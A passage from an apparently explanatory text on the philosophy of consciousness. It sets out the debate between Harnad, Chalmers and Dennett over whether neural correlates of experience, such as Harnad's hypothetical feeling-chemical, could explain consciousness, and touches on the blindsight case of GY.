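Harnad and Chalmers disagree about how much such research could achieve even if it succeeded. Harnad imagines a brain chemical that is present only in creatures that feel, and only while they are feeling. It would be a perfect correlate of the kind Koch hoped to find. In *On the “Easy Problem” (EP) vs. the “Hard Problem” (HP)*, Harnad allows that every human being's reports might confirm the link, but he still counts the chemical as part of the easy problem.

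In his reply to Humphrey, Harnad compared knowledge of such correlates to perfect weather forecasting without a theory of the weather. Dennett thought successful predictions could count as explanations. Nagel had once agreed with him that chemists explain the properties of a new plastic if they can predict them before anyone makes it. Dennett then pointed out that the vision researchers Ramachandran and Gregory had used their knowledge of the brain to predict an illusion of movement that nobody had experienced before.

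Harnad replied that chemists can explain why the plastic has its properties, whereas the vision researchers Ramachandran and Gregory could predict what people would feel but not explain why they would feel anything. The reply is fair, because the researchers assumed that people who see things have experiences. But their prediction came from a theory of how the brain processes vision and could have been wrong, so it was more than a record of past correlations.

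Chalmers agrees that a correlate would not by itself explain why there is experience. But he finds correlates useful in a way that Harnad does not, because any laws connecting the brain with experience would have to fit them. He told reporters after the bet that consciousness had begun as a very big philosophical mystery and was becoming one that we can get "a partial grip on scientifically".

Nobody can yet show that a correlate is as perfect as Harnad's chemical, because researchers would have to know when people and animals are feeling something, even in cases like GY's. If the chemical appeared in GY's brain whenever he guessed correctly, Phillips could say that GY had been seeing all along, while Michel and Lau could say that the chemical did not track feeling.
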